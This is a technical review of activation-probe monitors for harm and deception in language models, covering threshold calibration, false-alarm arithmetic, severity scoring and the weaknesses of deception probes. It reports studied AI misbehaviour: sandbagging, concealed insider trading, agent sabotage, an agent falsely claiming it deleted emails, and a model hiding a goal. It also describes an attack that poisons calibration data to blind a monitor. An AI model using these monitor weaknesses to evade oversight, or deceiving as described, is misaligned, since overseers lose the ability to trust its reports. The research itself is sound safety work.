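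*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), an earlier paper by the same author, describes a detector that uses only angles and learns from 200 safe prompts and no harmful ones. Harmful prompts lay at an unusually large angle in one model but not in another, so the detector flags angles that are either unusually large or unusually small. It therefore tests for unusual prompts, which is not quite the same as testing for harm. In the later study, a simpler angle method that also used only harmless prompts caught fewer than 5% of harmful prompts in every model at a 1% false-positive rate.

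No published test seems to compare the projection, the cosine and a combined rule along the same direction at the same false-positive rate. Such a test would take little compute, since it needs only one layer, one set of centred activations and one direction, with each rule's threshold set on separate harmless data. It should include a model whose norms vary widely, such as Gemma-2-9B-it, because otherwise the rules will perform almost the same. Reporting results separately for long and short activations would show whether cases like B and D are usually harmful or harmless.

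### A presence classifier followed by a severity estimate

None of these rules can recover information about severity that the concept direction doesn't contain. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) acknowledges that its probes for harmful content in Llama-3.1-8B predict only yes-or-no labels and that real deployments may need finer risk scores. A more direct design uses two classifiers. The first estimates how likely a message is to be harmful. If that estimate passes a threshold, the second, trained on graded labels, estimates how severe the harm is.

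Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence in *BingoGuard* that the second classifier is needed. They tested moderation models on 988 replies that experts had graded for severity. These models are language models that read text, not activation probes. The probability that a model gave to "unsafe" correlated only weakly with severity, and the models tended to be overconfident on the milder replies.

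For four levels of severity, the second classifier could be an ordinal probe:

P(level above k) = σ(u·h − c_k), for k = 1, 2, 3

The ordinal model has one set of weights u and three rising cut-offs. If u·h is 1 and the cut-offs are −1, 0.5 and 2, the probabilities of exceeding levels 1, 2 and 3 are 88%, 62% and 27%. Level 3 is the most likely at 35%, and the expected level is 2.8. An operator should keep all the probabilities, because a message that is certainly at level 3 and one that is equally likely to be at level 2 or 4 have the same expected level but may need different responses.

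The closest system in use is a moderation tool on a Singapore government platform. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, trained it on embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to summarise a text. One output classifies the text as safe or unsafe. For each harm category, the tool also gives the probability that the text reaches at least level 1 and the probability that it reaches level 2. If these probabilities are 50% and 45%, the text may well be harmless, but if it is harmful, it has a 90% chance of being at the higher level. If they are 98% and 10%, the text is almost certainly harmful but probably mild. With only a single score per category, these two texts could easily get similar scores.

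LionGuard 2 computes all its outputs for every text, and the safe-or-unsafe output contradicts the category outputs in about 4% of cases. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) describes another text-based system with separate outputs for harmfulness, type of harm and severity. Nobody seems to have published a test of the two-stage design on the monitored model's own activations.

Its main weakness is that any harmful message the first classifier misses never gets a severity estimate. If the first stage catches 80% of severe cases and the second recognises 90% of those as severe, the monitor recognises only 72% of severe cases. The missed cases may also be the most severe ones. In the earlier example of a probe that scores a crude insult above a request for help with a gas attack, a strict first threshold would send the insult to the second stage and drop the request. The first threshold should therefore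 be low, and the severity estimate should be used to decide which of the remaining cases need an urgent response.

The first classifier needs harmful and harmless examples, including harmless ones on dangerous subjects. The second needs considerably more careful data:

- **A written scale.** Yin and colleagues define levels 0 to 4 for each of 11 topics. For privacy, level 1 covers general discussion and level 4 covers instructions that someone could act on. *MME-Safety* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 10 that separates reversible, irreversible and lethal harm, and it grades the consequences regardless of how well a request hides its intent.
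- **Every level within every topic.** If all the weapons examples are severe and all the profanity is mild, the classifier can learn the topic instead of the severity. BingoGuard has 2,600 graded training examples, or about 47 for each combination of topic and level if they are spread evenly.
- **Harmless cases that pass the first stage.** A classifier trained only on real harms has to assign a level of harm to every false alarm it receives. Including false alarms at level 0 lets it correct some of the first stage's mistakes.
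- **Severity that varies independently of certainty.** Otherwise, the second classifier may learn to repeat the first one's confidence.

The source of the labels also matters. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model to write replies at each level, starting from 273 to 502 human-checked examples per level, and then labelled each new reply with the level of the model that wrote it. This method needs little human labelling, but a probe could learn to recognise each model's style. Human grades avoid that problem but are noisy, as in the high-stakes study by McKenzie and colleagues, so testing a severity probe on fine distinctions would probably require several ratings per message.

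## Choosing a threshold under a false-alarm budget

The builder of a monitor usually starts from the share of harmless messages that the operator can afford to flag. To find the matching threshold, the builder scores a set of harmless messages, sorts the scores and picks the value that only the permitted share exceeds. With 1,000 harmless messages and a budget of 1%, this is about the tenth-highest score. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule as

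τ = Q₁₋α(scores on harmless messages)

where τ is the threshold, α is the budget, and Q₁₋α is the score that a share 1 − α of the harmless messages do not exceed.

This method works even though raw scores have no natural unit. If every score doubles, the threshold doubles too, and the same messages trigger the alarm. The method also needs no harmful examples. But it only works as intended if the harmless set is large enough and resembles the messages the monitor will be used on.

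### When harm is rare

Suppose a monitor reads a million conversations, of which 100 are bad. Its TPR is 60% and its FPR is 1%:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad conversations | 60 | 40 |
| 999,900 harmless conversations | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only one in 168 alarms is real. The monitor isn't weak, since these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.97 if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A much stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. With the same curves, cutting the FPR to 0.006% would leave about 60 false alarms, but the monitor would catch only 10 of the 100 bad conversations.

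The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common the harm is. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe for detecting calls in which an AI agent leaks information. At the threshold used, the probe flags 5% of harmless calls, but 24% of the calls it flags are real leaks, probably because leaks were far more common in the test than misuse is in ordinary traffic.

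A second check on the flagged conversations helps more than a stricter threshold. Suppose a language model reads all 10,059 alarms, keeps 90% of the real ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones. That leaves 54 real alarms and 100 false ones, and the language model has read only 1% of the traffic. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reports that probes work well as the first stage of such a system. In other settings, the second model may have to read a larger share. In an offline test, *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) found that the system had to pass 35% of cases to the second model to keep 99% of that model's AUROC. The arithmetic also assumes that the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the probe, but a harmless question about nerve agents could easily cause a false alarm in both.

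### Counting false alarms per task

An agent may attempt the same task several times, and each attempt gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out how this adds up. If the monitor wrongly flags each harmless attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n attempts is

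1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, this is 23% for five attempts, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

Attempts at the same task are unlikely to be fully independent. If the monitor falsely flags 5% of attempts, the share of tasks flagged at least once in ten attempts could be as low as 5%, if the same tasks set it off every time, or as high as 50%, if no task sets it off twice. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* reports at least one flag in 59% of the agent's episodes. Independent errors at 5% per call would have produced about 69%, so the flags clustered, but not enough to make much difference.

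The solution is to set the threshold using the unit the operator cares about. If that unit is the task, the builder takes the highest score from each harmless task and sets the threshold at the quantile of those maxima that meets the false-alarm budget. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* takes this approach with sessions, limiting the share of harmless sessions that trigger an alarm, because a single false flag can interrupt a session.

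### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

A threshold set using a small sample can be badly wrong by chance. Gao calculates how many harmless cases a builder needs in order to be 95% confident that the true false-positive rate is at most 5%.

Suppose the builder plays it as safe as the data allow and sets the threshold at the highest harmless score. Call the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed q. The threshold is too low only if every case in the sample happens to fall below q. Each case has a 95% chance of doing so, so the probability for m independent cases is 0.95ᵐ. This is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59, so the builder needs at least 59. The general formula is

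m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For the same confidence, a 10% limit requires 29 cases, a 1% limit 299, and a 0.1% limit 2,995. Ten attempts at one task count as a single case.

A monitor that just meets these minimums may detect little. In Gao's test on the high-stakes messages from McKenzie and colleagues, the calibration set had 69 independent cases, so the 5% threshold had to be the highest harmless score. The activation probe then flagged 1% of harmless test messages, well under budget, but caught only 50% of the high-stakes ones. More harmless cases would have allowed a lower threshold. In another test, with 372 cases, Gao could use the twelfth-highest score as the threshold.

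A test with an agent that operates business software had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few for any threshold to meet even a 10% false-alarm limit with 95% confidence. The monitor was therefore set never to raise an alarm, which is why its FPR was zero.

### A high AUROC and no detections

Gao tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent's tools return. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each case ten times. The monitors read its activations just after it received a planted instruction and predicted whether it would obey. One monitor, a probe on the average activation of the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts, but at its 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. At its 10% threshold it caught four.

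A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch few cases because AUROC mostly reflects comparisons with typical harmless attempts, while the threshold depends on the few that score highest. Here the threshold was based on the highest score in each harmless case, which raised it further. The monitor also raised no false alarms in the test at either setting, so its thresholds were stricter than they needed to be. The test had only 38 cases, fewer than the 40 Gao had planned as a minimum, and a monitor that caught 5% of such cases would still miss all 38 about one time in seven. The result shows that a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 can be useless as an alarm, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens.

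Two other monitors in the same test erred in the opposite direction. Their thresholds were set to flag 10% of harmless cases but flagged 18.7% and 20%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been only 0.2%, so their distributions probably differed.

AUROC can even fall when detection at the chosen threshold improves. Gao trained a probe that predicts refusals to do well specifically at FPRs below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. At the 5% setting, the same approach reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

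### Thresholds set on the wrong harmless data

Tehabsim and colleagues measured what happens when the harmless calibration messages differ from real traffic. For each of four chat models, they trained a linear probe on 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. They set a 5% threshold using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then counted false alarms on ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain prompts from real users. They also set a new threshold on ToxicChat prompts and compared how many jailbreaks each threshold caught, averaged over twelve kinds:

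| Model | False alarms on ToxicChat | False alarms on WildChat | Jailbreaks caught, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The false-alarm rates were about 2.5 to 5 times the budget. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but all eight rates were higher. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to roughly 5%, but lowered detection by 20 to 36 percentage points. Much of the high detection at the Dolly threshold therefore came from setting that threshold too low. With a budget of 1%, the probes caught only 19–42% of jailbreaks, even though their average AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.95.

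The training data probably widened the gap. Of the 800 harmless training prompts, 300 also came from Dolly, so the probe had learned to give prompts of that style low scores, even though the calibration prompts themselves were new to it. A builder should therefore avoid calibrating on a source also used for training.

The averages also hide attacks that a detector misses almost entirely. One kind of jailbreak adds an optimised string of characters to the end of a request. The Llama-2 probe had an AUROC of 0.88 on these attacks but caught only 0.2% of them at the 5% setting. Another detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with stored examples. It caught 11% of the same attacks on Llama-2 at an FPR of 5.4%, and 100% at an FPR of 7.6%. The attack prompts all share one underlying request, so their scores are presumably close together, just below the threshold.

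Calibration data can also be too difficult. The cyber misuse monitor's 5% threshold came from harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. At that threshold, the monitor flagged 5.4% of new sessions of that kind but 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. An operator with mostly ordinary users could lower the threshold and catch more attacks within the same budget, but security professionals would see more false alarms.

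Sometimes recalibration can't help. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors that read text for planted instructions, describes one that gives very high scores to harmless documents. Keeping its false-positive rate at 1% requires setting the threshold to the highest possible score, where the detector misses at least 98% of the attacks hidden in documents of that kind.

### When the monitored model changes

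A threshold can also become outdated when the underlying model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and their 1% FPR thresholds fixed while updating the model. Across 18 tests, the FPR at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one, where detection also dropped from 74% to 37%. The largest rise was from 1.0% to 15.1%, when the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so checking it alone would not have revealed these shifts.

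Most of the change in the false-positive rate (FPR) came from changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores. Shifting and stretching the old scores to match the new average and spread predicted the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 checks. Shifting alone did so in 73%.

Repairing the threshold takes little compute, since it only requires running stored harmless prompts through the new model and taking the quantile again. Shire and Kim tried this in nine tests, and it brought the FPR back to between 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%. However, an attacker who can add to the stored prompts can raise the threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% budget, the threshold is about the tenth-highest score, so adding ten high-scoring harmful prompts can raise it above the score of every harmless prompt. When Shire and Kim did this, detection fell below 2%.

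Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, applies the same idea to the whole range of scores, so that each score corresponds to the same false-positive rate from one release to the next. For example, a given score might always mean that one harmless message in 1,000 scores higher. In Berlin's test on security detectors, the observed false-positive rates were within 2.3% of the intended ones for rates between 10% and 0.1%. This gives the score a stable unit, but it measures rarity among harmless messages, not severity.

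### Rounding errors near the threshold

A score can vary slightly even when the model and message are the same. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of addition, which can change with the number of messages the hardware processes together (the batch size). Khatri (2026) measured this effect in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* with 768 probes for film-review sentiment and spam, across three models, three batch sizes and three number formats.

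In bfloat16, a compact number format, changing the batch size typically moved an activation by about 1% of its length, or 0.2 for an activation of norm 20. If that change pointed in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the projection onto the probe direction would typically move by about 0.003. The real figure is probably somewhat larger, because Khatri found that the noise is strongest along the directions in which activations vary most. Either way, only scores very close to the threshold can cross it. When the probes were run on the prompt, changing the batch size changed 0.076% of their verdicts.

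The effect is larger once the model starts to write. A rounding error can change which of two nearly equally likely words the model picks, and the text then continues differently. When the probes were applied to the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts changed. The rate was 12.9% where the text had diverged and 0.15% where it had not, so most of the changes came from differences in the text. In float32, a more precise format, changing only the batch size changed none of 201,960 verdicts.

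The changes went in both directions about equally often, and the TPR at a 1% FPR moved by at most 0.34 percentage points. So rounding hardly affects a monitor's overall rates, but it can make an individual alarm hard to reproduce. An operator who wants to check an alarm should rescore the saved text instead of regenerating the reply. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to rounding than these, because safety probes work on harder cases with smaller margins. Rounding would be especially likely to change whether a monitor flags attacks that cluster just below its threshold, as those on Llama-2 seem to.

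### What normalising activations could fix

Dividing each activation by its norm would remove only some false alarms. Suppose activations A and B from the earlier examples both come from harmless messages. A comes from a chemistry lesson about poisons and has a norm of 20, while B has an unusually large norm of 60. Both have a projection of 6, which exceeds a cut-off of 5, but only A exceeds a cosine cut-off of 0.2.

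Normalising fixes the false alarm for the long activation but not the one for the chemistry lesson, whose activation is as closely aligned with the harm direction as many harmful activations are. Fixing the second would take a better direction, for example one trained on more harmless chemistry, or a second check by another model.

No published study seems to have measured what share of false alarms is of each kind. Shire and Kim's split into shift and spread comes nearest, but it doesn't separate length from direction. Making every activation 20% longer would change both the average projection and the spread, and changing the activations' direction could too. An experimenter could measure the share directly by keeping each false alarm's cosine, replacing its norm with the average for harmless messages, and checking whether the projection still exceeds the threshold. With an average norm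 of 20, the long activation's projection would drop to 2, while the chemistry lesson's would stay at 6. The experimenter should also count the harmless messages with short activations that this replacement pushes over the threshold.

Activation length is probably a minor cause of false alarms for monitors that read the last prompt token in Llama and Qwen models, where Aparin and Gaintseva found little variation in norms. Even an unusually long activation would raise the projection by about a fifth, so it could cause a false alarm only if the message was already close to the threshold. Correcting for length could help more in Gemma-2-9B-it.

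A monitor that scores every token has more to gain from normalising, mostly because of the attention sink at the first token. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, this token's activation is identical for every prompt and has a norm of about 593, roughly 14 times the typical value. If its cosine with the monitor's direction were 0.02, its projection would be about 12. A monitor that takes the maximum token score would then give every message a score of at least 12, and a threshold above that would miss any token of typical norm whose cosine was below about 0.28. Skipping the first token, as suggested earlier, avoids this without normalising.

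Harmless text that resembles harmful text also seems to cause false alarms. Shire and Kim tested their probes on 250 safe prompts that sound harmful. At one layer of Mistral-7B, a probe with a 1% threshold flagged 5% of them before the update to the chat version and 48% after it. The prompts' wording seems a more likely cause than the length of their activation vectors, but this test didn't separate the two.

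Normalising might also help a threshold work under new conditions, even if it doesn't improve detection. *Cannot Wait to Verify* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, compares activations to decide when to refresh a calculation. A fixed threshold on their cosine was more stable across text positions and models than one on their squared distance. But *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) finds that how far activations move between tokens and between layers helps predict whether a reasoning model's answer is correct. Replacing distance with cosine made the prediction much weaker, and sometimes worse than guessing. Neither paper covers projections onto a concept direction, so a builder would have to test normalisation on the monitor itself.

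### Ranking alarms for review

Few operators could have people read all 10,059 alarms in the earlier example. If reviewers have time for about 500, the operator can use the size of the score to choose which ones they read. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes that when review capacity is fixed, only the order of the scores matters. Any rescaling that keeps the order selects the same cases, so the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities.

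With the bell curves from the earlier example, the 524 highest-scoring alarms would include about 24 of the 60 real ones, compared with about three in a random selection of the same size.

Gains in practice may be smaller. Another paper, *Confidently Wrong* (2026), examines how to find a language model's mistakes in answering financial questions. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, ranking them by probe score found 26–40% of the model's confident mistakes, while rankings based on the model's output found 7–25%. Random checks would find about 20%, so the probes helped only moderately. The output rankings did badly almost by definition, because a confident mistake looks fine from the output.

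Ranking by score puts the clearest cases first, but these may not be the most severe, as in the earlier example of the crude insult and the gas attack. If the operator also has a severity estimate, multiplying it by the probability of harm gives a better order. Suppose the insult is 95% likely to be harmful and has a severity of 1, while the request about the gas attack is 30% likely to be harmful but is rated 100 times as severe. The products are 0.95 and 30, so the request about the gas attack ranks first.

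Without a severity estimate, the operator could keep a separate queue for each type of harm, so that insults don't crowd out requests about weapons. It would also make sense to use some of the review time to check a random sample of alarms from lower in each queue, because otherwise nobody would find out how many serious cases had been ranked too low.

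## What deception and harm monitors show

Meeting a false-alarm budget limits how often harmless text triggers a monitor, but it doesn't show what the monitor responds to. Researchers have tested what deception probes respond to by running them on confessions, jokes, acted lies and reports in which AI agents misdescribed their own work. Harm monitors have had less testing of this kind, although the size of the score would be most useful for harm.

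### The Apollo probes

Most research on deception probes builds on work by Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI models. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another used simple role-play. They tested the probes on cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests (sandbagging).

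The monitor averages a response's token scores, so the response's score is a rescaled average projection. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception, the monitor caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

The 1% figure is weak evidence of how often the monitor flags honest answers in situations where a lie is tempting. The AUROC between honest and deceptive responses, which ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, gives a rough estimate. If the scores of ordinary chat, honest responses and deceptive responses all follow bell curves of equal width, and the monitor catches 97.5% of the deceptive responses, it would flag 0.8% of the honest ones at an AUROC of 0.999 and 30% at 0.96.

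The probe's mistakes suggest that a monitor can confuse the salience of deception with its presence. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a short summary of the work, reports that the probe gave high scores to honest confessions of earlier deception, which discuss deception but contain none. It also gave high scores to some plainly honest text for no obvious reason. The probe fired far less on unrelated chat, so it may partly detect text related to deception rather than deceptive text.

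*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, tests the same probes on sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, characters with false beliefs such as a medieval peasant, and deceptive lines that the model only recites or translates. The model isn't trying to mislead anyone in these cases, but the probes often have high false-positive rates.

### What raises a deception score

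The training method is a partial explanation. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used the same design with Gemma-2-9B-it in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Each training example has an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, followed by a response that is only the start of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the". Because the end of the statement is missing, the probe can't learn whether the statement is true, only how the instruction changed the model's activations.

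Researchers trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The wording of the instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the facts explained 2.5% and the layer 2.7%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive. The instruction could change that intent, but it could also change how far the model represents itself as playing a part.

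With Apollo's wording, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten datasets. The lowest figure came from questions that pressure the model to lie about facts it knows. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe usually gave honest answers higher scores than deceptive ones. In one question, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allow it to omit or downplay problems, and the probe scored a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

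They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception. The best single probe, chosen on separate data, raised the average AUROC only from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because they chose after seeing the results. In a fairer test on artificial examples of each kind, the matching probe beat the one using Apollo's wording in 12 of 16 cases, but it was among the three best probes in only 8. A specialised probe can probably help an operator who knows which kind of deception to expect, but not reliably.

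The specialised probes don't offer an easy way to tell how serious a lie is. The probes for white lies and for forgery belong to a group whose scores had an average correlation of about 0.85, so comparing their scores would help little in telling which kind of lie the model had told.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for other things that a high score could mean. They built tests in which the true answer differs from the false one in some unrelated way. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is true but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is false but follows it. In another, earlier examples make a false answer more probable than the true one. In a third, the model plays a character who privately believes something false.

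Eight earlier probes, all linear, each failed at least one of the three tests. Many strongly tracked whether the model had followed its instructions or how probable the reply was. A reply's probability is a form of the model's confidence in its next tokens, so some deception scores partly measure that confidence instead of deception. A new linear probe, trained on simple facts that included answers in conflict with the instructions, passed all three tests. The earlier failures therefore seem to come mainly from the training data rather than from the use of a single direction.

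*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tests whether the probes detect how uncertain the model is about its next token. In Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, removing the part of the score that this uncertainty could explain changed the AUROC by at most 0.004. This is compatible with the previous result, because a model can be quite certain about its next token even when someone else has inserted a reply that the model was unlikely to write.

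Style mattered much more. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but they collapsed when the same kind of text appeared in eight other styles. Adding varied styles to the training data brought the AUROC back to about 0.98, even on styles left out of training. The paper also reports that a single direction reached only 0.61–0.80, while five or more dimensions recovered the signal. A linear probe also uses a single direction, so the lower scores presumably come from directions found by some other method. They are still a reason not to use the projection onto one direction as a measure of how much deception a text contains.

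In the worst case, a higher score is evidence of honesty. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a blog post, describes probes for five small models, trained on Apollo's role-play responses and tested on its sandbagging responses. The AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273 in all five. The post acknowledges that the formats differ, since the role-play responses are dialogues and the sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers. The small models also only read these responses, which the 70-billion-parameter model had written. Even in a 1-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on sandbagging scored at least 0.99 on held-out sandbagging examples, which suggests that some superficial feature separates the two classes. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* similarly reports that the directions a deception probe weights most heavily appear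 to encode surface features of its training data.

### Sabotage and lies that the text does not reveal

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) use probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", which avoids the question of intent. A response counts as a knowing falsehood if the model believes that at least one of its statements is false. The label is binary, so a response with ten such statements counts the same as a response with one. The full training set has 152,980 labelled transcripts of 28 kinds, from a dataset that the researchers believe is the largest of its type.

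To detect sabotage by an AI agent, they stop after each step and add a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They insert the answer "No" and score it, then do the same with "Yes". For an agent that has just sabotaged its task, "No" is the lie and should score higher. The monitor uses the difference. For the raw score of a linear probe, this is

(w·h_No + b) − (w·h_Yes + b) = w·(h_No − h_Yes)

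where h_No and h_Yes are the activations after each answer. The offset cancels, and so does everything the two activations have in common. Suppose a harmless transcript about fraud scores 9 with "No" and 8 with "Yes", while a dull transcript that contains sabotage scores 4 and −1. The "No" scores alone rank the harmless transcript higher, but the differences are 1 and 5. This is a direct remedy for probes that respond to the subject of deception. (Most of the paper's probes aren't linear, so for them the cancellation is only approximate.)

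Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the differences for innocent steps. They used the same innocent steps in the test, so the false-positive rate was 1% by construction, and they warn that false positives could be a problem in realistic use. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3, a language model that read the transcript. The AUROCs were much closer. In one of the two test environments, the best probe reached 98.7% and the best text monitor reached 97.7%.

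The researchers also tested lies that no reader could detect from the text. They trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. The model was meant to behave like the original with free-tier customers. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, but flagged only 2% of the responses in which the model denied the same goal to free customers. The researchers suggest that the model in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal when it talks to free customers. If that is right, the probe's score depends on the model's state and not only on its words, as a deception monitor's score should.

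Another test used politically sensitive questions on which some models make false statements. A separate language model rated, as a percentage, how confident it was that each answer contained a falsehood. The paper calls answers above 90 "maximally deceptive" and those below 10 "fully truthful", and leaves out the rest. This treats confidence as intensity. An answer with one obvious falsehood could easily score 95, while an answer full of subtle distortions might score 60. AUROCs were at least 98% in all but the smallest model, but because the middle was left out, they don't show whether a monitor would give a partly misleading answer a middling score.

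### Overlap among the highest scores

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on agents that carry out everyday tasks with email, shopping and other applications. In one case, an agent ran out of database queries and deleted no emails, then reported that it had deleted all the ones the user wanted gone. The paper calls this falsification, which means explicitly claiming something that the record of the agent's actions contradicts.

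They ran the agents' transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a logistic regression probe on its activations. A run's score is its highest token score. On runs by Gemini models, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979 for falsification. With a threshold that flags 5% of neutral turns, it caught all 37 deceptive runs. It caught 56.8% of them at 2% and only 18.9% at 1%.

The table divides the scores into bands at those three thresholds. The last column gives the share of deceptive runs that each band would contain if both groups followed bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC.

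| Score band | Share of neutral turns | Deceptive runs | Expected from bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1% | 7 (19%) | 71% |
| Second | 1% | 14 (38%) | 9% |
| Third | 3% | 16 (43%) | 10% |
| Lowest | 95% | 0 | 11% |

The AUROC is good because all 37 deceptive runs score high, but 30 of them score below the top 1% of neutral turns. The deceptive runs' scores also fall within a narrow range. If the neutral scores followed a bell curve, the 1% and 2% thresholds would be only about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. A small shift in the scores, for instance after a model update, could therefore triple the detection rate or cut it by two thirds.

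Past a certain point, a higher score was no stronger as evidence of deception, and may have been weaker. The highest band contains 19% of the deceptive runs and 1% of the neutral turns, a ratio of 19. The ratio is 38 in the second band and 14 in the third. The top two bands contain 7 and 14 deceptive runs, so the decline from 38 to 19 could be chance, but the result is far from the steady increase assumed in a logistic regression probe. Reviewers would gain little here by starting with the highest scores.

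Taking the highest token score may be part of the reason, since one stray token can put a neutral turn at the top of the ranking. The false-positive rate is also per turn, while the detection rate is per run, and runs average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would flag 15% of innocent runs. An AUROC of 0.979 rules that out if it was computed over whole runs, so the false alarms probably cluster in a few innocent runs.

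This probe used activations from GLM as it read what Gemini had written, so it also can't have detected Gemini's intent. It detects signs in the transcript that a report is false. That is useful, but it differs from the hidden-goal test in FIBS, where the probe used activations from the model that was lying.

### Harm probes with yes-or-no labels

High scores from harm probes are also hard to interpret. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B for each of 55 kinds of harm, including employment scams, racial hate and weapons. Each probe learned from ten harmful and ten safe prompts and outputs a probability. The team used the highest of the 55 probabilities to classify a prompt as harmful or safe. Average accuracy was 90% on held-out prompts of the same kind, but 65% on harmful requests and maths questions from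 other collections.

The 55 harm probes are nearly copies of each other, so their scores are unlikely to identify the type of harm. In all layers but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the squared length of the 55 weight vectors. If the vectors are about equally long, a typical one is about 13 degrees from that direction. In the published lists of top-scoring words, the probes for weapons and for data theft share nine of their ten words. The probes may be so similar partly because they all contrast harm with safe prompts from the same source.

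Those lists also show why the probability shouldn't be read as severity. In the middle of the model, the weapons probe scored "the" at 0.94 and "terrorism" at 0.88. The score for "the" may reflect the surrounding text, but it clearly doesn't measure how dangerous the word is. The paper's heatmaps make this harder to notice because they rescale the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, so even a harmless prompt has a word in the darkest red.

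Other harm monitors use different scales, and none of them measures severity:

- In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 1. A request that scores 2 is twice as far from the harmless average as a typical harmful request, which doesn't make it twice as harmful.
- *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) presents a linear probe that gives the probability that an agent's whole run is unsafe. Its training gives safe and unsafe runs equal total weight, so a score of 50% means even odds only where half of all runs are unsafe.
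- Chen and colleagues, whose monitor measures harm along a refusal direction, expect about 97.5% of harmless prompts to fall below its threshold of two standard deviations above the harmless average. That is right for a bell curve, but for a distribution of unknown shape, up to 20% could lie above it.

The refusal direction can also become a less reliable measure of harm when developers fine-tune a model on harmless data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable* reports that such a model can refuse less while its activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A monitor that relies on refusal may then miss harmful requests that a harm probe would detect.

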